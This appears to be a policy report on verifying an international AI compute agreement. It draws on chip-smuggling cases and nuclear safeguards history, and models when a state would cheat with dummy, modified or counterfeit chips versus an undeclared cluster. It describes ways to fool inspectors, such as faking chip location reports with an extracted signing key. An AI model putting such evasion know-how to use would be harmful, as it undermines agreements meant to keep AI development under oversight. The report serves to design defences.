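Prosecutors say that Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports from the indictment that during one audit, an auditor was elsewhere enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Sun allegedly supplied photos and videos of the dummies instead.

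Inspectors could test for false leases like these without opening any boxes, by checking whether the company has enough power. By Scher and Thiergart's ratio, 80,000 H100s would need about 96 megawatts, so a company that claims to be running that many must be able to show a very large power supply. Company-1 could avoid part of this problem by presenting the servers as stored. A server in storage draws no power and does no work, so a dummy only has to look like a real one.

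A verifier could close this gap by choosing stored servers at random and having them switched on in front of inspectors. The replicas in this case would have failed immediately. A state could respond by using weaker servers that do start up, but these would cost more and would still have to pass the benchmarks described earlier.

The case also suggests that chips are easiest to take before the servers containing them are installed. The alleged conspirators diverted whole servers at that stage, so they did not have to empty working racks in front of a data centre's staff.

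AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. No trial has yet tested the prosecutors' account of the audits.

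### Passing an inspection without stand-ins

A smuggler needs a stand-in only if someone checks again after the chips are gone. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions schemes in which smugglers removed accelerators from servers after an inspection. It also mentions an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia, used them to pass audits, and then shipped the chips onward. If that happened, even a perfect test of each chip during the audit would have found nothing wrong, because the chips were genuine.

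A large order can prompt an inspection that fails to stop the diversion. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes a Chinese electrical appliance company that ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. A broker had the company set up a shell company in Malaysia to hide its identity. The order was so big that Nvidia required an inspection by its own staff. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling, which excludes attempts known to have failed, still includes the 2,400 chips.

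Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that rents out AI computing from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The case began with this gap of about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. Epoch AI counts these chips as about 111,000 H100-equivalents because it assumes that most are from the newer Blackwell generation.

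A gap like this doesn't prove smuggling, because chips could be in transit, in storage or awaiting installation at the time of the count. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of the Bloomberg investigation, Megaspeed denied wrongdoing and Nvidia said that inspections had accounted for all the chips. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, later reported that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. That finding is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show where the chips are.

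In the Megaspeed case, chip accounting based on customs and data centre records was enough to raise a serious question about 50,000 chips, but not to settle it. A cheater with enough convincing dummies could have made the two counts agree.

### Hiding the gap and hiding the cluster

A state that moves chips to an undeclared cluster and leaves dummies in their place has to avoid detection in both the inventory check and the search for the cluster.

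Let *q*₁ be the chance that the inventory check exposes the dummies and *q*₂ the chance that the search finds the cluster. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)

The state avoids detection only if both fail. If *q*₁ is 50% and *q*₂ is 30%, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, so the verifier has a 65% chance of detecting the scheme.

This calculation assumes that the two checks are independent, but they might fail together. For example, a state with an informant inside the verifier could learn which chips inspectors will test and which buildings they suspect. In the worst case for the verifier, the weaker check catches only schemes that the stronger one would also catch, so the overall chance of detection is the larger of *q*₁ and *q*₂.

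Each check could also tend to catch schemes that the other misses. A state might assign its most capable people to the dummies and hide the cluster poorly, or the reverse. At best, the two checks never catch the same scheme, so the chance that at least one succeeds is the sum of their separate chances, up to 100%.

The table applies this to three inventory checks of different quality, with a 30% chance of finding the cluster in each case. The values of *q*₁ are illustrative.

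| Inventory check | *q*₁ | Overall chance if independent | Possible range if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors accept photos | 5% | 33.5% | 30–35% |
| Inspectors visit and test a few chips | 50% | 65% | 50–80% |
| Inspectors test a large random sample | 99% | 99.3% | 99–100% |

Independence matters most in the middle row, because with photos nearly all the chance of detection comes from the search, and with a good random sample nearly all of it comes from the inventory. A few hundred well-chosen tests could therefore make this combined scheme very risky, even for a state that is good at hiding buildings.

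Inspectors can also repeat the inventory check, and the dummies have to pass every time unless the state brings the real chips back. If each inspection had an independent 50% chance of exposing the dummies, two inspections would have a 75% chance and four would have a 94% chance. In the Supermicro case, however, the same staging method was apparently good enough to try twice.

Finding that chips are missing can also help inspectors search for them, even if they can't prove who took them. For example, if inspectors find that 50,000 chips are missing, they know roughly how much hardware to look for. If those chips were H100s in a single place, they would draw about 60 megawatts. The formula leaves out this benefit because it treats *q*₂ as fixed.

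A state that built its cluster from chips it had never declared would not need dummies. No chips would be missing from the inventory, so the verifier's chance of catching the state in this example would fall from 65% to 30%.

### Whether anyone has used counterfeit or altered chips

Epoch AI does not describe any of its 12 cases as involving a counterfeit or secretly altered accelerator. The stand-ins in the Supermicro case were non-working replicas. This fits the costs set out earlier, since a smuggler doesn't need to redesign a chip to deceive an inspector who checks only the stickers.

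The absence of altered chips from known smuggling cases is weak evidence that they don't exist. Smugglers' customers want genuine Nvidia hardware that performs as advertised, and a successfully altered chip would look ordinary and might never be caught. The known stand-ins reflect the checks that smugglers faced, so a verifier with better checks should expect more convincing ones.

The nearest well-documented example of altering AI chips on a large scale was lawful and carried out by the manufacturer, Nvidia. The first US export controls restricted chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that Nvidia responded by modifying finished A100s. Its chips contain tiny electrical fuses that it can blow after manufacture to switch off defective parts. Nvidia blew fuses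 on the A100s to slow their connections enough to sell them in China as A800s, leaving their processing power unchanged.

The officials who wrote the controls didn't know about the fuses, so they assumed that a chip for the Chinese market would take years to design. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that former officials understood the problem by December 2022, but the government did not close the gap until October 2023. A verifier could make a similar mistake if it relied on a chip's published specifications to judge what the chip could become. The risk is greatest with a state that controls a chip designer, because outsiders may not know which features of a finished chip the designer can still change.

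### Differences between smugglers and a cheating state

The smuggling cases provide much more evidence about inventory checks than about searches. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so buyers there have had little reason to hide them from their own government. Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* and found that many notices named the Nvidia products the armed forces wanted. Official military channels published these notices. A state cheating on an agreement would have to keep such purchases secret, and the smuggling cases don't show how well it could do so.

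Most of the known smugglers were companies and brokers, and they had to work in countries whose governments might investigate them. A state cheating at home could control the police, the customs records and the inspectors' access to its buildings, and it could make better dummies. But it would have to hide a secret cluster for months, whereas a smuggler only has to deliver the chips and collect the money. Costello traced a network of 374 companies and institutions around the Chinese military's purchases, so private smuggling isn't always clearly separate from state procurement.

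According to AsiaOne, the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors announced charges in March 2026, almost two and a half years later. Supermicro's compliance staff and US officials had become suspicious before then, but many of the servers were already gone. A state that needed a cluster for only six months could have finished its training run several times before the charges. The detection rates in Epoch AI's model are for catching a cheater eventually, which is easier than stopping the cheating in time.

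The known cases are also not a fair sample, because big schemes leave customs records and make compliance staff suspicious, while small ones can disappear among ordinary sales. C4ADS searched public records for smaller flows and found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together, these purchases and shipments are worth less than 1% of the sales in the Supermicro case. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the records named explicitly.

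More recent cases involve newer chips. PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that the people charged in August included one Nvidia employee and two Super Micro employees. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* identifies the chips as B300s, from the Blackwell generation. Constantin reports that US prosecutors charged a California man in early October with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. These are charges rather than convictions, and they do not establish which data centres the chips ended up in.

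Demand for smuggled chips has depended on what buyers could get legally. CSIS, citing reporting by The Information, says there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could still sell the A800 and the similar H800 in China, because these chips were nearly as good as the banned ones. A strict compute agreement would leave states without such an alternative, so the amount of smuggling under export controls may be a poor guide to how hard they would try to cheat.

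## Which route states took under nuclear and missile agreements

Several states have cheated on nuclear agreements while foreign inspectors were visiting their declared sites, as a state cheating on an AI compute agreement would have to do. In a 2023 review of arms control, Baker found no known case of a state secretly taking enough nuclear material for a weapon from a fully inspected site, but did find several states that built secret sites without inspectors noticing. Cheaters therefore seem to prefer undeclared sites, though the individual cases are less clear-cut.

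### Inspections built around declared sites

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, commits almost every state without nuclear weapons never to acquire them. These states may still use nuclear energy, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they don't turn nuclear material into weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors check the accounts by counting items, weighing containers and analysing samples. For the most sensitive material, they aim for at least a 90% chance of noticing if enough for one weapon goes missing. The IAEA puts that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

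Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under such agreements, and routine inspections did not reveal them. The agreements gave inspectors little power to look beyond declared sites. According to experts Baker cites, the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought few states could build them, and doubted that governments would accept inspectors with wide access.

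The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) took a similar approach to missiles. The INF Treaty banned missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and START I and New START reduced long-range weapons. Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other side's inspectors counted and measured them. Inspectors visited only declared sites, so each side relied on satellites and spies to find anything hidden.

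Baker found no known major failure in these three systems, and only one accusation of serious, secret cheating. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile, which Russia had been working on for about five years. Five years later, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of them, less than a fifteenth of the number of intermediate-range missiles the Soviet Union had before the treaty.

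Baker tentatively judges the monitoring adequate. But a five-year delay in detection would be far too long for catching a six-month training run. The missile monitoring was also rarely tested, since neither side is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed.

### Iraq used both routes

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear research centre twice a year. The declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider powers.

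The first inspection team visited Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, and noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for that purpose. Soon afterwards, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium. Inspectors eventually photographed nearly 100 heavy vehicles carrying the equipment away from a military camp. In July 1991 Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium.

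Even under these inspections, Iraq concealed the importance of Rashdiya, its main centre for centrifuge work (Albright, 1997, *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*). Defectors had identified the site in 1991, but Iraq gave a full account only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

Iraq also misused declared facilities. It irradiated undeclared fuel in an inspected reactor and separated 2.7 grams of plutonium from it. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to build a weapon using 39.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from inspected reactor fuel. It aimed to finish within six months, which was the usual gap between inspections.

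Baker counts this as a plan that Iraq never carried out. Iraq extracted none of the uranium, but Albright reports that workers had already cut the ends off one fuel element when bombing stopped the project in January 1991. Britain's Iraq Inquiry records that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel and removed it. Iraq had turned to declared material because its secret enrichment plants were still years from producing enough.

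### North Korea's samples did not match its declaration

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its initial declaration, North Korea reported extracting a small amount of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

Plutonium extraction leaves radioactive waste, and the isotopes in the plutonium and the waste should match. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in 1993 that North Korea's did not. The mismatch pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared and waste that it had not shown. The analysis suggested several extraction operations but could not establish whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

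Inspectors then looked for the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. Extracting a kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Inspectors had visited a building that appeared to have one storey, but satellite images showed that it had a hidden lower floor. At another suspected waste site, workers had covered the ground with earth and planted trees.

North Korea called both sites military, refused to let inspectors take samples there, and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It later accused the IAEA of fabricating the discrepancies. In 2002 the IAEA still could not verify the original declaration (IAEA 2002).

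In an AI agreement, the nearest equivalent would be leaving chips out of the first declaration. But testing the declared chips would not expose the omission, because they carry no physical trace of the chips a state held back.

### South Korea listed fuel that was no longer there

In 1981, South Korean scientists put a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium into an inspected research reactor in Seoul. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that they dissolved the assembly in April and May 1982 to separate plutonium. South Korea's inventory of 31 May listed it as still in the reactor, and a report the following year listed it as discarded fuel that had never been irradiated.

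These false entries served the same purpose as a dummy chip. The first evidence came 15 years later, when the IAEA found two particles containing plutonium in samples from the site. Further samples confirmed the finding in 2003. South Korea admitted the experiment in 2004 and said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge.

The assembly had contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of the amount inspectors aim to detect. The IAEA Board of Governors (2004) called the failure to report South Korea's experiments a serious concern but noted that the quantities were not significant. The case provides little evidence on whether a state could divert enough material for a weapon, but it shows that a false inventory can go undetected for years if inspectors have no independent test.

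### What changed after Iraq

The discovery of Iraq's programme led the IAEA to use its existing powers to require states to provide design information, such as floor plans, earlier than before. Inspectors check these plans against the building during and after construction, sometimes with equipment that can detect altered rooms or nearby underground ones. The same kind of check could expose a hidden room in a declared data centre.

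The agency also began environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for particles of nuclear material. They found the traces in Seoul this way.

Other changes needed each state's consent. In the 1990s, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which supplements a state's safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it must report more of its nuclear-related activities and facilities, such as uranium mines, centrifuge factories and other buildings on nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere else in the country, and to investigate further if the samples do not resolve their questions. According to the IAEA, 144 states had protocols in force by June 2025.

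South Korea's case suggests that the protocol helped expose undeclared nuclear work. It twice refused to let the IAEA visit a laser research centre, in 2002 and 2003, but allowed a visit in March 2004, a month after its protocol took effect. That August, in its first declaration under the protocol, it disclosed that scientists had secretly enriched uranium in 2000. In Iran, the IAEA used its access under the protocol in 2019 and 2020 to find man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations.

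Inspectors gain little from the right to visit a site if they don't know where to look. Baker identifies four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers granted after the war.

Confirming that a state has no secret sites is also slow. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both agreements. It was still evaluating whether another 61 had undeclared materials or activities.

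The IAEA has also changed how it plans inspections. In acquisition path analysis, its staff work out the technically plausible ways a state could obtain material for a weapon. One path might begin with spent fuel from a declared reactor and continue through a secret plant that extracts the plutonium. Analysts estimate how long each step would take, then choose checks that could detect the attempt in time. They consider the state's capabilities without judging its intentions.

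Nuclear inspections can differ from one country to another. If a state has no plant for extracting plutonium, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency may inspect its spent fuel less often and its enrichment plants more. For chips, one path to cheating would be to put dummies in a declared data centre and the real chips in a secret building.

### Whether states really prefer undeclared sites

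Inspections may explain why states built secret facilities. If inspectors are likely to notice material missing from declared sites but have little power to search elsewhere, a cheater has good reason to use an undeclared site. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement with weak chip tests and a strong search for hidden clusters would give states more reason to cheat inside declared data centres.

Iraq's case gives some support to this displacement argument, although a bombing influenced its choice more than inspections did. In the 1970s, Iraq tried to buy reactors that would have been open to inspectors, and Albright reports that Iraq is now thought to have planned to use them secretly to make plutonium. Israel bombed one of the reactors in 1981. Iraq then decided to enrich uranium in secret, and the head of the enrichment programme later told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without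 the attack.

The public record also omits cheating that nobody discovered. Suppose ten states cheat at declared sites and ten build secret ones. If investigators uncover 20% of the cheating at declared sites and 80% of the secret sites, the record will contain two cases of cheating at declared sites and eight secret sites. Secret sites will appear four times as common, even though states chose both routes equally often.

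The IAEA has acknowledged a similar limit in its own findings. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a collection of report extracts, includes the agency's warning that finding no indication of prohibited activity does not prove there is none.

Baker gives reasons to think few nuclear weapons programmes remain unknown. A state that wants weapons for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about them, and a new government may reveal its predecessor's secrets. A state that had trained a forbidden AI model might prefer to use it quietly, so successful cheating could be easier to miss under an AI agreement than under a nuclear one.

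There are also very few cases. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty as non-nuclear states. Leaving aside Iraq's unfinished attempt, none of them is known to have secretly diverted a weapon's worth of material from an inspected site. But if each had a one-in-four chance of trying, independently of the others, the chance that none would do so is

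0.75⁷ = 13%

The record therefore fits a strong preference for secret sites, but it can't rule out that a sizeable minority of cheaters would use declared ones.

### How chips differ from nuclear material

Chips are easier to account for than uranium because each one is either in its slot or missing. A state can take a little uranium from each of many containers, so the IAEA makes quick measurements of many containers to catch large losses and precise measurements of a random sample to catch small ones. Modified chips bring back the problem of small losses, though, because a state can hide a fraction of each chip's working time.

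The IAEA wants assurance that a state has not diverted declared material from a declared facility, or produced or processed undeclared material there. In its report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) warns that the longer it cannot verify the country's declared stocks, the greater the risk that it cannot give this assurance. Chip inspectors would similarly have to look for missing chips and for hidden work on the chips that remain.

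New supplies of advanced chips are easier to track than uranium because the chips come from a few factories. Iraq obtained some of its unreported uranium as a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser. The missile treaties are a precedent for monitoring factories. At three missile assembly sites, teams of 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and checked everything leaving that was large enough to contain a banned missile.

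But chips give off no telltale radiation. Wiping a surface can reveal uranium particles years after an experiment, whereas a state could remove its servers from a secret room and leave nothing so distinctive behind. Inspectors would have to examine the machines or rely on less specific evidence, such as an oversized electricity supply like the one at Tarmiya.

Chips also have many lawful uses. States rarely have a peaceful reason to hide an enrichment plant, but an unreported data centre might belong to a company that had failed to register it. Unless failing to declare a data centre were itself a violation, inspectors would still have to find out what its chips were doing.

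An undeclared cluster would also be much quicker to set up than a secret nuclear programme. Iraq spent more than $1 billion on enrichment over about a decade and had not made enough material for a weapon. A state that kept finished chips out of its first declaration could start using them as soon as it had somewhere to run them. Undeclared sites may therefore be more attractive under an AI agreement than they were under the nuclear ones.

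## Comparing the two routes by cost, risk of detection and payoff

A state that decided to cheat would have to weigh the cost of each route against the chance of getting caught. Baker and colleagues expect it to take the route least likely to be detected, unless that route costs much more. A simple model shows how much more it would have to cost to change the state's choice.

### A model of the choice

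The expected payoff of either route is

(1 − *q*)*V* − *K* − *qL*

where *V* is the value of the extra computing to the state, *K* is the cost of the scheme, *q* is the chance that the verifier catches it in time to stop the state from benefiting, and *L* is what the state loses if that happens. *L* could include sanctions, the withdrawal of security guarantees or an attack on the data centres, all of which Baker and colleagues list as possible responses. Keeping to the agreement has a payoff of zero.

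Suppose *V* and *L* are the same for both routes, and let the subscripts *s* and *h* stand for substitution and a hidden, undeclared cluster. The state prefers substitution if

(1 − *q*ₛ)*V* − *K*ₛ − *q*ₛ*L* > (1 − *q*ₕ)*V* − *K*ₕ − *q*ₕ*L*

which simplifies to

(*q*ₕ − *q*ₛ)(*V* + *L*) > *K*ₛ − *K*ₕ

The left side is what the state gains from the lower risk. It includes both *V* and *L* because a state that is caught loses the computing and suffers the penalty. The right side is the extra cost of substitution.

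As an illustration, let *V* be $20 billion, *L* $30 billion, *K*ₛ $6 billion and *K*ₕ $3 billion. Substitution is then the better choice if its chance of detection is more than 3 ÷ 50, or six percentage points, lower. If the verifier would catch 30% of undeclared clusters and 20% of substitution schemes, the payoffs in billions of dollars are

undeclared cluster: 0.7 × 20 − 3 − 0.3 × 30 = 2

substitution: 0.8 × 20 − 6 − 0.2 × 30 = 4

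Substitution costs twice as much but has twice the payoff.

In this model, a state does better to comply once *q* exceeds (*V* − *K*) ÷ (*V* + *L*), which is 34% for the cluster and 28% for substitution.

### Why cost decides little when the stakes are high

A more expensive route is justified if it reduces the risk of detection by at least the difference in cost divided by *V* + *L*. This threshold falls as the stakes grow.

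| *V* + *L* | Reduction in detection risk that justifies spending $3 billion more |
|---|---|
| $5 billion | 60 percentage points |
| $50 billion | 6 percentage points |
| $500 billion | 0.6 percentage points |

A government that expects AI to decide its military position would be near the bottom of this table. Even with $50 billion at stake, cutting the risk of detection by one percentage point is worth $500 million. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents costs an estimated $450 million, so the state could spend that much again on concealment and still come out ahead if it cut the risk by one point.

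Cost matters more to a state that expects only a modest benefit from cheating. Some things, such as an advanced chip factory, a state can't get quickly however much it spends. Spending can also increase the risk of detection, because it usually brings in more suppliers and staff who could reveal the scheme.

### Getting caught in time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI development. If one secretly resumes and the other finds out soon enough, the other resumes too and they are back in a race. In Gan's main example, each country values a pause that both keep at 2.5, breaking it undetected at 3.2 and the race at 1.0. Breaking the pause gains a country 0.7 if it works and loses it 1.5 if it fails, so it stops paying when the chance of detection reaches

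0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5) = 32%

Gan chose these values for illustration. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That risk might deter a government that calculates carefully, but it would offer little protection against one that miscalculates.

The time available to respond also shrinks. In the example, a country that is behind at the start of the agreement would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, because both countries keep adding computing power that a secret project could use. Monitoring that catches 32% of attempts within 12 months would catch about 17% within 5.74 months.

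Gan does not distinguish between substituted chips and undeclared clusters. A shorter window helps a cheater on either route, but the routes take different amounts of time to prepare. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that evidence of a scheme reaches the verifier. A cluster that takes three months to set up in an existing building and then runs for six has a 17% chance of exposure. If technicians spend a year altering 50,000 chips before six months of hidden work, the chance is 30%. Altered firmware that operators could load in a few weeks would remove the chip route's disadvantage.

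### The routes side by side

The table compares ways to gain 10,000 H100-equivalents. Dummy chips have their own column because they conceal that real chips are missing, and the state then has to run those real chips in an undeclared cluster.

| | Dummies and diverted chips | Modified chips | Counterfeit chips | Undeclared cluster of unlisted chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $210 million for a site, power and staff, plus the stand-ins and lost declared work | Finding a flaw and altering about 50,000 chips; cheaper than buying the hardware for a cluster if under about $4,800 each | Design, masks and a large production run; probably the highest | About $450 million, or $210 million if the state already has the chips |
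| Accomplices | Technicians, inventory managers and the cluster's staff | A small security team and operators; more technicians for physical changes | Designers, factory workers and testers | Builders, suppliers and perhaps 300 staff |
| Time needed | Short if a site is ready | Weeks for firmware once there is a working attack; perhaps a year for physical changes | Probably years, unless the state already has a suitable design | Short with chips and a building; longer with new construction |
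| Gain per chip, in H100-equivalents | 1 | 0.06 to 0.41 | 0.2 if 20% faster than declared; 1 if twice as fast | 1 |
| Detectability | High if inspectors test a random sample | Low in ordinary benchmarks; higher with power meters and checks of declared work | High if identity keys are missing; low if the maker cooperates | Moderate for one large site; low for small or disguised sites |
| What discovery would prove | Deliberate deception, but not where the real chips went | Tampering, though the state might blame a fault or a supplier | Deception involving a manufacturer, but not how the state used the extra speed | Undeclared capacity, but not what it computed |

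How much the state stands to lose depends partly on what inspectors can prove. A state would struggle to explain a dead board with a false serial number as an accident, but it could call altered firmware a bug. When evidence is unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from requests for an explanation to focused investigations, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties.

Suppose the state expects to lose only $10 billion if inspectors find altered chips, but $30 billion if they find an undeclared cluster. With a 30% chance of detection, the cluster still has a payoff of $2 billion. Substitution would match that even with a 40% chance of detection:

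0.6 × 20 − 6 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

The state might therefore choose substitution even though it was more likely to be caught.

The model also leaves out penalties for schemes discovered after the computing is finished. Altered circuits would stay in the racks as evidence, whereas a state could restore the original firmware or dismantle a cluster. A 10% chance of a $30 billion penalty would cost the state $3 billion on average, equal to the cost difference between the two routes.

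### Four settings in which the ranking changes

The chances of detection below are guesses chosen to illustrate the reasoning. The payoffs are in billions of dollars and use the same values of *V*, *L* and *K* as before. "Substitution" here means modified or counterfeit chips, not dummies, because dummies also require a hidden cluster.

| Setting | Chance of catching a cluster | Cluster's payoff | Chance of catching substitution | Substitution's payoff |
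|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of an agreement, with unlisted chips | 20% | 7 | 40% | −6 |
| Mature regime with tight custody of chips | 60% | −13 | 20% | 4 |
| Remote reports from chips, no inspectors | 25% | 4.5 | 5% | 11.5 |
| State makes its own chips; inspectors don't count them | 20% | 7 | 20% | 4 |
| State makes its own chips; inspectors count them | 60% | −13 | 20% | 4 |

At the start of an agreement, a state with unlisted chips would do better with an undeclared cluster than with substituted chips. It has already paid for the chips, doesn't need to break their security and leaves no gap in a declared inventory. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post on the AI Futures Project's plan, reports an estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% of today's stock of 20.2 million would be about 303,000 chips, enough for 30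 clusters of 10,000.

In a mature regime with tight custody, the state can no longer supply an undeclared cluster with new chips unnoticed. If it takes chips from declared sites and leaves dummies, a few hundred random tests could expose the scheme. With substitution, the modified chips stay in their racks, so the custody records remain correct. Substitution has the higher payoff here only because the example assumes that chip tests are weak. If the verifier could catch 30% of these schemes, substitution's payoff would be −$1 billion and the state would do better to comply. A state that hid chips at the start could also keep using them until they wore out.

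Compliance-locked chips would make the two routes more alike, because the state would have to modify chips on either one. Baker and colleagues point out that an undeclared cluster built from locked chips would soon become useless. The state would have to break the locks to keep using it. Older chips without locks would not need modifying for use in an undeclared cluster.

Substitution has its greatest advantage when the verifier relies on remote reports and has no inspectors. A state that had extracted a chip's signing key could fake the chip's location, though it might not have to move the chip at all. With nobody measuring its power use or testing its speed, a modified chip could send false reports and spend nearly all its time on forbidden work. The state would then need about 10,000 modified chips, compared with 50,000 if it could hide forbidden work in only a fifth of each chip's time.

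Scher and colleagues think current chip security probably would not withstand an attack by a state, and point out that owners could refuse the firmware updates needed for tracking. Baker and colleagues discuss having a verifier check firmware by demanding quick replies from chips at random moments, but note that this may not work if the operator has cut the chips off from outside networks for security. A state could still run an undeclared cluster on chips that were never registered, because those chips don't have to report.

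A state that makes its own accelerators is better off making extra chips for an undeclared cluster, unless foreign inspectors count what its factories produce. In that case, it has more reason to build a hidden feature into the chips they count.

Such a state could also understate a new chip's speed without making a second version of the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could roughly check the stated speed by comparing the chip with known ones.

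A state that makes its own chips may still have few to spare. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire concludes from public performance and production data that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. A state with a smaller declared fleet has less room to hide work in it, and loses a larger share of its lawful computing with each chip it diverts. A state with more computing power would also leave the verifier less time. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader, compared with 12 months in the main case.

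### Reasons to expect substitution

Substitution becomes more attractive as other checks improve. A verifier can station inspectors at the few factories that make advanced chips and keep searching for secret sites, but it may still be unable to tell whether a chip is reporting accurately. A cheating state can practise on its own chips until an attack works, but it has no comparable way to test whether foreign satellites and spies will find a cluster. Modified chips also need no new building or power supply.

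The state might not have to modify every AI chip. Baker and colleagues warn that an altered main processor in a server could give genuine AI chips instructions that never appear in the chips' logs. The 50,000 H100s in the earlier example would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers, so altering only the main processors could involve far fewer devices. As a defence, Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip should require the others in its cluster to prove that they are running the approved software.

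The main argument against substitution is that power meters and devices on network links can reveal unexplained work even if a chip's own records are false. This limits how much hidden computing each chip can do. A state that hid a fifth of each chip's time would need 500,000 H100s to gain the equivalent of 100,000. Once inspectors discovered the method, they could also look for it at every other site. Substitution therefore suits a state that has a very large declared fleet and wants a modest amount of extra computing.

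### Reasons to expect undeclared clusters

An undeclared cluster can use ordinary chips running ordinary software. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that smugglers have already moved far more genuine chips than a cluster of 10,000 would need. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each of several clusters of 5,000 chips.

More efficient chips would make clusters easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a workload that needs 10 megawatts today would need about 2.4 megawatts in three years. A falling compute threshold would also require searches for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail before the other checks do.

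These arguments depend on the state having chips, a condition Scher and Thiergart make explicit. If the verifier monitors factories, a state relying on chips it hid at the start won't benefit from later improvements in efficiency. The smugglers also never had to evade foreign inspectors inside China.

People involved in the cheating could also reveal it. Scher and colleagues expect states to accept an agreement as strict as theirs only if concern about AI is widespread, and think whistleblowers would be likely in that case. A cluster's builders, suppliers and operators would give the verifier more potential sources than a small team working on firmware would.

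Undeclared clusters look like the greater risk in an agreement's first years, when some existing chips may be missing from the declarations. The risk of substitution grows as custody improves and hidden chips wear out, unless chip tests and outside measurements improve too.

### When the computing isn't equally valuable

The model uses the same *V* for both routes, but computing done in spare moments on declared chips may be worth less than computing in a dedicated cluster. The state might have to interrupt a training run whenever inspectors visited, and would still have to get the results out of a monitored building.

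Suppose this lowers the value of substitution's computing from $20 billion to $15 billion. To match a cluster with a 30% chance of detection, substitution would need a chance of about 16%:

0.844 × 15 − 6 − 0.156 × 30 ≈ 2

Its advantage in detection would have to be more than 14 percentage points, compared with six when the computing is equally valuable.

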